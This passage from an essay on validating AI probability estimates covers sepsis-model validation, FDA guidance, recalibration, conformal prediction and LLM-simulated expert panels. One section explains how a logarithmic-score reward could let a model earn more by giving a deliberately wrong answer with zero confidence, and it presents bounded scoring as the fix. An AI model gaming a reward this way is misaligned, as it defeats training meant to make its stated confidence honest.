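A forecasting record belongs to a particular system with particular inputs. The gap between the ten best Metaculus bots and all 274 shows that a user can infer little about any one system from the claim that "AI forecasters" have caught up with people. Cassi's record applies only if someone uses Cassi's system, on questions like those in the tournament and with the same kind of information. Within those limits, the argument from the record is sound. Someone who would act on the median forecast of a group of superforecasters for next month's inflation figure has no good reason, on present evidence, to reject the number from the best AI systems.

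If a question has a well-traded market, the market price is the natural starting point, because it is free and most AI entries do no better. An AI system is worth using there only if it improves on the price. If there is no market, the relevant record is the one the system achieved without seeing any price, and few developers publish that record.

Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how much infections would fall if a government required vaccination. Astral Codex Ten reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts it spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

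For American survey experiments, the record justifies using a model to decide what to test. A health agency with twenty candidate messages and money to test four could have a model rank them, which would probably lead to better choices than picking at random. The agency should also ask people for forecasts, since Bickley reports that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, so the agency should be more careful with its forecasts for other groups.

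The agency would still need real participants to find out how well the four messages work. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people, and they distinguish exploring ideas from confirming an effect. The record for ranking messages is good enough for exploring ideas, but it doesn't cover confirming an effect. Whether any of it extends to laboratory science is a separate question.

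## The view that a number must be validated on the task in hand

A system that matches superforecasters on elections and interest rates may never have had its toxicity predictions scored. A stricter view, common among statisticians and regulators, is that the drug developer's committee should not rely on the system's 90% estimate until someone has compared its past probabilities for similar compounds with the outcomes.

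On this view, calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, as the move to a safer chemical family showed. A good record on other subjects would not reveal such a change. Statisticians therefore ask for external validation, a test on cases from outside the development data, preferably from the place where people will use the model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, built a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had properly tested it.

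*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

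At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the cases it caught. Wong, Otles and colleagues also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

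Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the gap between the two results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan study used federal surveillance criteria and also counted diagnostic codes supported by clinical signs, so the two groups were measuring how well the model predicted different events. The committee could have the same problem, since "damages the liver" might mean raised enzymes in rats or liver failure in people.

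The patients differed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external tests. Epic's own figures may well have been right for the sites where Epic measured them.

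In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
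|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Part of the gain may come from matching definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the new version on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and the 2026 study used the same definition to identify cases. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

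Even after local tuning, the same score has different meanings at different hospitals. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. The AUROC also depends on the unit of analysis. Michigan's was 0.82 when the researchers judged whole encounters, but 0.72 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed later in the stay. The second figure is more relevant to a nurse who has to respond to a single score.

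Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. They cite a 2023 article by Van Calster and colleagues, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version.

### The FDA's context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this view in its advice to drug companies. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust in a model's performance "for a particular" context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. The company has to establish that trust with evidence, and under this definition it can't show that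 a model is credible in general.

The FDA recommends seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the context of use, and assesses the risk of using the model. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. Last, it determines whether the model is adequate for that use. Riskier uses call for more stringent tests and more oversight.

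The committee might be deciding whether to run the extra liver study before the first human dose. One possible context of use is to skip the study for small molecules from certain chemical families if the model's probability of toxicity is below 0.2. The company would then need evidence that the probabilities are accurate around 0.2 for those families. If chemists used the same model only to decide which of 500 molecules to make first, a good AUROC would be enough, since only the order would matter.

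For a language model, the description should include the prompt and version, because Kim and Kang found that changing only the preceding text could turn underconfident token scores into overconfident ones. FDA also has a section on keeping a model's outputs credible over its life cycle, which matters for models that developers update every few months.

The FDA guidance excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to the chemists' choice among 500 molecules, although it does list reducing the number of animal toxicology studies as an example of a use it covers. Its recommendations are not binding, and the US health department's database still listed the guidance as a draft in late July 2026, a year and a half after its release.

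### Platt scaling and other recalibration

Once a team has outcomes for relevant cases, it can use them to correct the model's probabilities as well as to test them. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, makes the correction with two fitted numbers, a and b:

p' = sigmoid(a · logit(p) + b)

Here p is the model's probability and p' is the corrected probability. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts log-odds back into a probability.

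The number a controls how extreme the probabilities are. If a is between 0 and 1, it pulls them towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. If a is above 1, it pushes them towards 0 or 1. The number b raises or lowers all the probabilities by multiplying the odds by eᵇ.

The team chooses the values of a and b that give the corrected probabilities the best score on past cases, usually the logarithmic score, which is ln(p') if the event happened and ln(1 − p') if it didn't. For the 100 compounds, the best fit is a = 0.39 and b = 0, which turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3, the observed frequencies. The same formula would turn 0.99 into 0.85, but that correction is an extrapolation because none of the 100 compounds had a figure of 0.99.

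When the base rate changes, b has to change too. In the safer family, where 10% of compounds are toxic instead of 50%, the overall odds of toxicity fall from 1:1 to 1:9. Setting b to ln(1/9), or about −2.2, turns the original 0.9 into 0.21, the frequency in the earlier example. The team needs only the new base rate to make this correction, but the method assumes that the model still gives 0.9 to the same shares of toxic and harmless compounds as before.

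Platt scaling leaves the ranking of cases unchanged as long as a is positive, because the logit and sigmoid are both increasing functions, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant both preserve order. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays at 0.70 for the 100 compounds. Platt scaling could also have made the first Epic model's probabilities more accurate at Michigan, but the model's AUROC would have stayed at 0.63.

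Temperature scaling is a simpler version that keeps b at zero and fits only a. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases, chosen to best match the outcomes. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more cases, and it may give different probabilities the same corrected value, which can change the AUROC slightly.

The precision of all these corrections is limited by the number of outcomes used to fit them. If 35 of 50 compounds were toxic, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%. A committee with a decision threshold of 60% couldn't be sure that the true rate was above it, even with a corrected probability of 0.7. Fitting a separate correction for each chemical family would leave even fewer outcomes for each.

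### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead gives a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, and it doesn't require the model's own scores to be calibrated.

Suppose a company uses a model to predict the dose at which a compound starts to harm the liver. The company has measured the real dose for nine earlier compounds that were not used to train the model, and these form the calibration set. The model's absolute errors on them, in milligrams, were 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 21.

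For 80% coverage, the company adds one to the number of compounds, multiplies the result by 0.8 to get 8, and takes the eighth-smallest error, 15 mg. If the model predicts 60 mg for a new compound, the interval is 60 ± 15 mg, or 45 to 75 mg. For 90% coverage, the company takes the ninth-smallest error, and the interval is 39 to 81 mg. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the company ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

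The method works because, if the new compound is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. For 95% coverage, the company would need the tenth-smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to include every possible dose. A finite interval with 99% coverage requires at least 99 calibration cases.

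For a question with a fixed list of answers, the same procedure yields a prediction set. The "error" can be one minus the model's score for the correct answer. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main choice. Suppose the calibration cases give a cut-off of 0.7, and the model scores the new compound at 0.55 for no liver damage, 0.35 for mild damage and 0.10 for severe damage. The set includes every answer with a score of at least 0.3 (one minus the cut-off), so it is "none or mild". A weak model produces large sets, and a set with all three answers means the model can't rule anything out at the chosen coverage.

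The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the nine old compounds come from one chemical family and the new one comes from another.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over cases. If 80% of compounds belong to a family whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a family whose intervals contain it 70% of the time, overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. But the interval for a compound known to belong to the second family has only a 70% chance of containing the true value. Calibrating each family separately solves this if each has enough cases.

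The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With only nine compounds and a target of 80%, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A company that happened to draw nine easy compounds would get intervals that are too narrow and would have no way of knowing.

### Reweighting when the cases have changed

If the new cases differ from the calibration cases in a known way, the company can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Each calibration case's weight is the density ratio, which is how common that kind of case is among the new cases divided by how common it is in the calibration set.

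Suppose three of the nine compounds, those with errors of 8, 12 and 21, belong to a family that makes up two-thirds of the new compounds. That family is one-third of the calibration set, so each of its compounds gets a weight of 2. The other family is two-thirds of the calibration set and one-third of the new compounds, so each of its compounds gets a weight of 0.5. The new compound belongs to the first family, so it also gets a weight of 2, and its error is treated as infinite. The total weight is 11, and 80% of that is 8.8.

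The company adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error. The running total is 7 at an error of 15 and 9 at an error of 21, so the company has to use 21, and the interval widens from ±15 to ±21. The nine compounds now carry only as much information as six equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw².

If all the new compounds came from a family with a single member in the calibration set, that member would have a weight of 9 and the other eight would have a weight of zero. The new compound's weight would also be 9, half of the total, so an 80% interval would have to be infinite, which is valid but useless.

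Reweighting relies on the strong assumption that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that the same kind of input still leads to the same outcomes. If a compound is more dangerous in people than it was in the earlier studies, reweighting those studies will not reveal it. The weights must also be accurate, and in practice the company has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell new cases from old ones.

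Lin and colleagues explain that such estimates are infeasible for raw text because the range of possible prompts is too vast. They first use a separate model to convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then estimate the ratios from those numbers. A new prompt can still have such a large weight that the prediction set includes every answer, so they replace its weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

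This makes the sets smaller but weakens the guarantee. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a term that measures how much the model's errors on the new cases differ from its errors on the old ones. Calculating that term requires outcomes for the new cases.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 16 open language models with multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, with a target coverage of 90%. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. It helped most where the standard method had fallen furthest short, though some pairs of subjects still missed the target. The method can therefore reduce the loss of coverage caused by a change of subject, but exam questions with six options are very different from an open scientific hypothesis. The method also requires a batch of new prompts to estimate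 the weights, which a committee with one unusual question doesn't have.

### Training against a proper scoring rule

Recalibration and conformal prediction leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train a language model to state better probabilities. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stating high confidence carries no penalty.

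Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and with c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer with 90% confidence receives a reward of −0.81, while a wrong answer with 10% confidence receives −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance receives 0.09.

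If the developers used the logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, the model could earn a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying to answer correctly. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward avoids this problem if the scoring rule is bounded.

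*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does use the logarithmic score, but it avoids the problem by rewarding only the model's confidence. The model writes its answer first, and that answer stays fixed when it states its confidence, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer.

Both methods greatly improved calibration on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on trivia questions that require combining several passages. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 after conventional reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

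Bani-Harouni and colleagues reduced an eight-billion-parameter model's error on general trivia from 0.35 to 0.02. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.86, which Platt scaling could not have achieved. However, a small separate model trained on the language model's internal state did about as well, with an error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.82. A developer with enough outcomes can therefore get much of the benefit without retraining the language model.

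The training carries over to other subjects only in part. Damani and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.21 on six other sets of questions, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues saw a large improvement on medical exam questions but none on common-sense ones. Outside its training subject, the confidences that Damani and colleagues' model gave to contradictory answers also tended to add up to more than 100%. A committee could check for this by asking separately for the probability that the compound is toxic and the probability that it is harmless. Both studies used small models, of at most nine billion parameters.

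### When there are no past cases

The main objection to requiring validation is that new scientific questions often have no past cases with known outcomes. Michigan's hospitals produced 38,455 test cases in less than a year, but a company with the first drug of its kind has none. How much this matters depends on the method and on whether any related cases exist.

| Method | No relevant outcomes | Outcomes for related cases only |
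|---|---|---|
| External validation | Impossible until outcomes arrive | Measures performance on the related cases |
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Nothing to fit | Correction may be wrong for the new cases |
| Standard conformal prediction | Set includes every possible answer | Coverage may fall below the target |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | Set includes every possible answer | Can help if the weights are good and enough old cases are similar |
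| Training with a proper scoring rule | Still gives a probability, but nobody can check it | Probably improves calibration, by an unknown amount |

Training is the only method in the table that gives an informative answer without relevant outcomes, which makes it the easiest to misuse. With no calibration cases, conformal prediction produces a set so large that the user can see something is missing. But a 90% from a trained model looks the same whether or not the question resembles its training data.

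Defenders of validation can reply that many questions are less new than they look. Nobody has tested this compound in people, but companies have tested many other small molecules for liver damage, and those results can serve as calibration cases. Someone still has to decide which molecules are similar enough, and a broader group provides more cases but less relevant ones.

The company can also collect outcomes by running the model for a year, recording a probability for every compound without acting on it, and then comparing the probabilities with the study results. This works if results arrive within months. For slower questions, the company could score the model on an earlier sign of harm, such as whether the compound kills liver cells in a dish, but that would validate only the model's predictions about cells in a dish. The dispute over how to define sepsis shows how much such a substitution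 can matter.

Validation is even harder for rare hazards. If a company tests 100 similar compounds and none is toxic, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The company would need about 300 harmless results in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. The committee's threshold is 1% when the loss is a hundred times the cost of the precaution, so few companies would have enough cases to show that skipping the precaution is justified.

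A strict rule against unvalidated numbers may leave the committee relying on an expert whose forecasts nobody has scored either. The case for requiring validation is strongest where outcomes are plentiful and easy to collect, as they were for sepsis, because a hospital then has little excuse for skipping the test. For a question such as whether a new kind of gene therapy will cause cancer twenty years later, nobody can validate a probability in time for the decision, so people will have to judge which past cases are relevant and how much weight to give them.

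## The view that AI estimates belong inside a structured expert process

Scientists have long had to estimate risks that nobody can validate in time, and they often ask a panel of experts. Structured elicitation is a fixed protocol for obtaining, checking and combining the experts' probability judgements. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a US government assessment of five nuclear power plants, in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

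Nobody will ever observe some of these quantities, such as the probability that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds, given a certain kind of attacker and certain defences. As with a single compound, one outcome would reveal little about the probability, and neither a person nor a machine can build a forecasting record on exactly this question.

On this view, a language model can contribute to a structured expert estimate if it works under the same rules as the human experts. It gets the same briefing and the same precisely worded question, gives written reasons, and reconsiders its answer after reading the others' arguments. Ideally, the weight given to its estimate depends on how well it answers questions with known answers. This is attractive partly for practical reasons, since a three-round study takes three to four months and some experts charge several hundred dollars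 an hour.

### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator writes a briefing and a precise question. In the first round, each expert works alone and returns an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments, including the reasons for any unusual estimate. In the second round, each expert revises the estimate or keeps it. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much, and the panel's estimate is usually the mean or median of the final estimates.

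Suppose the drug developer's committee asks four toxicologists for the probability that its compound damages the liver, and they answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The fourth explains that the body turns the compound into a substance that caused liver failure with an older drug. The others hadn't known this, so they raise their estimates. Anonymity helps because nobody has to give way to a senior colleague or defend an earlier answer in public.

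The same procedure can also go wrong if the fourth toxicologist drops to 25% just because the others are lower. The panel then loses its most important evidence and looks more certain. Agreement in the final round is therefore informative only if the written reasons explain it.

### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in 1991, instead weights experts by their answers to seed questions. These are questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.

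For each seed question, an expert gives three values that they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins.

The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from this pattern. With sᵢ for the observed share in bin i, pᵢ for the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and N for the number of seed questions, the analyst computes

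D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and compares D with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

| 20 seed questions | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxicologist | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.83 |
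| Language model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst chooses a reference range that covers everyone's answers plus a margin, and computes Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the reference range that falls in bin i. If the toxicologist's ranges fill the middle 40% of the reference range and the model's fill the middle 10%, her information score is 0.55 and the model's is 1.76.

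An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. The toxicologist's weight is 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and the model's is about 0.0002, so she gets 99.95% of the total weight. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

Making the model's ranges four times as wide would lower its information score to 0.55. If that also raised its calibration score to 0.83, the model would have the same weight as the toxicologist. Under this scheme, overconfidence removes nearly all of an estimator's weight, far more than wide ranges do.

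The seed questions used to weight a model should be about results that appeared after its training. The weight, like a forecasting record, applies only to the version of the model and the kind of prompt that were tested. A model can easily answer hundreds of seed questions, which makes its score more precise, but an analyst could also generate a thousand simulated experts and keep the one that scored best by chance. The classical model also scores each expert separately, so five near-copies of one AI model would together get five times its weight.

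### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz give every role in the Delphi method to a language model. A prompt assigns each of five panellists a persona, which describes an expert's background and way of reasoning. The cybersecurity panel has a defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The model then acts as mediator and writes a neutral, anonymous summary, after which the personas revise their answers.

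Since the target quantities have no known values, Lorenz and Fritz look for ways the method could fail. They require the estimates to be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and to respond sensibly to evidence. They count relevant written reasons and agreement with human panels as supporting evidence.

The questions with known answers came from three benchmarks that test AI agents on hacking tasks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The two frontier models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

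| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true rates, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true rates, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Mean error in percentage points, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Mean error in percentage points, Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Mean error from guessing the other agents' average | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Correlation within each type of task, names shown | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
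| Correlation within each type of task, names withheld | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

The prompts in the last row withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, leaving only the numbers. Most of the accuracy returned when the prompts identified the agents, so the models had evidently used prior knowledge of them. For example, one persona placed GPT-4o between a stronger model and a weaker one.

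Simple recall doesn't explain the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models for the Cybench rates without giving them any other information, the mean errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points. But filling a gap in a list of similar agents is much easier than estimating how many hospitals criminals will attack. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the panel had to extrapolate because the hidden agent had beaten every agent in the briefing. These tests also used a single round of answers, so they measure the accuracy of five averaged personas without Delphi feedback.

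The stated ranges did much worse than the point estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. A committee judging whether a risk could plausibly exceed its threshold needs the range as much as the estimate.

The comparisons with human panels are harder to interpret. In an earlier study, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with help from language models of varying skill. The two panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was 5.0 points from one of them, and Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points from the same one. Because the human panels disagreed this much, being close to one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

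Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's protocol to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They weighted the personas' answers equally instead of by performance on seed questions. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, against 120 mm for the human panel. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The 2019 study was published before both models' training cut-offs, so its results may have been in their training data, but the models' estimates still differed from the panel's.

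A simulated panel is easy to consult again when evidence changes. The GPT-5.1 run cost about $17 and took 24 minutes. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. They claim only that the procedure can take in new evidence, not that a shift of this size is correct.

### How often a model's ranges contain the truth

Bayesian elicitation turns someone's knowledge of an unknown quantity into a probability distribution, often so that an analyst can combine it with data later. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval.

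The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort made the intervals wider but didn't significantly improve coverage. On one set of US health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. An error like that would be dangerous in a risk assessment because all the models could agree on a figure that is far too low.

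Conformal prediction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues say the intervals had to become two to five times as wide, but their formula places each bound two to five times the original full width from the estimate, which makes the intervals four to ten times as wide. The correction also needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each combination of model and subject. An analyst who has collected those could also use them as seed questions.

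### Filling in causal networks

Risk analysts often break a large question into a causal network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on its causes. The network needs many conditional probabilities, sometimes more than experts have time to estimate. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked language models for such probabilities in eighty published networks, from healthcare to finance, and reported meaningful results.

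Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, did the same for a network on how city greenery and drainage reduce stormwater runoff and moderate the local climate. They simplified the task with a "noisy-OR" rule, which needs only the probability that each cause produces the effect alone, plus a "leak" probability for unlisted causes. Suppose heavy rain alone floods a street with probability 0.6, a blocked drain alone does so with probability 0.3, and the leak is 0.05. With both causes present, the probability of a flood is

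1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.05) = 0.73

For ten causes, the rule needs 11 numbers, while a full table would need 1,024.

The models' probabilities were coherent, varied little between runs and ranked the scenarios in a plausible order of risk. But individual probabilities differed from the experts', and some errors spread through the network. If a model gave 0.3 instead of 0.6 for heavy rain, the flood probability above would fall to 0.53, and every estimate that depends on it would change too. A model could repeat this error in every run, so low variation wouldn't reveal it. Kandris and colleagues conclude that models can supply a first draft for experts to supervise. That seems about right, given that the result is so far known only from a conference abstract.

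The danger is greater when an analyst multiplies many estimates from the same model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from an AI-assisted attack from the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. If a model overstates the chance of success at each of five steps by a tenth, the estimate for the whole attack is 61% too high. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but a model that overrates AI capabilities at one step probably does so at the others.

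### How many experts five personas are worth

Averaging several experts helps because their errors partly cancel. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n experts has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

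Five personas whose errors correlate at 0.9 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 experts.

| Correlation between errors | 5 panellists | 20 panellists | Unlimited panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for language models. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as the price of a house. The errors had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Most of these tests used one small model and all concerned statistical regressions, so the errors of today's best models could be less correlated on other questions.

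Treating such answers as independent makes the panel overconfident. Suppose each of five personas has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of 4.5 points, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would be 9.6 points. Zou and Liu show that if an analyst keeps adding answers with the same bias and treats them as independent, the combined range shrinks towards a single wrong value.

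Assigning different personas to the same model adds little independence to its estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware risk, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback round, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4, so the personas' estimates had nearly converged without any new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from differences between base models.

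Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. The ransomware study's worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. When asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers, though the human panel had used $550,000. In the feedback round, the one persona on Opus 4.1 that had read the question correctly lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed that the estimate was unusually high.

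Rewording the question to state that the victim had paid solved the problem, and all ten personas then started within 6% of $550,000. Zou and Liu traced much of the shared error in their study to a similar misunderstanding, in which models estimated each feature's effect on its own instead of with the other features held fixed. Removing that part of the error lowered the correlation between models from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. On a test with randomly chosen true values, however, the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above. Checking how the panellists understood the question may therefore help more than adding panellists.

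Some systems are designed without independent judgments. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) have a single model write a discussion among five simulated energy experts, who must agree on one answer to each item. They prompt the experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, and the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words. Readers can use the transcripts to trace how the model reached each answer, but because one model wrote them all, they are not evidence that five independent experts would agree.

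Human experts' errors are correlated too, because they read the same journals and often trained in the same places. But a mixed panel should still count each model only once. Suppose a toxicologist and five personas of one model each have an error variance of σ², the personas' errors correlate at 0.9, and the toxicologist's errors are independent of theirs. Averaging all six answers gives an error variance of 0.67σ². Averaging the personas first, so that the model and the toxicologist each get half the weight, reduces it to 0.48σ².

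### When human panellists see the model's figure

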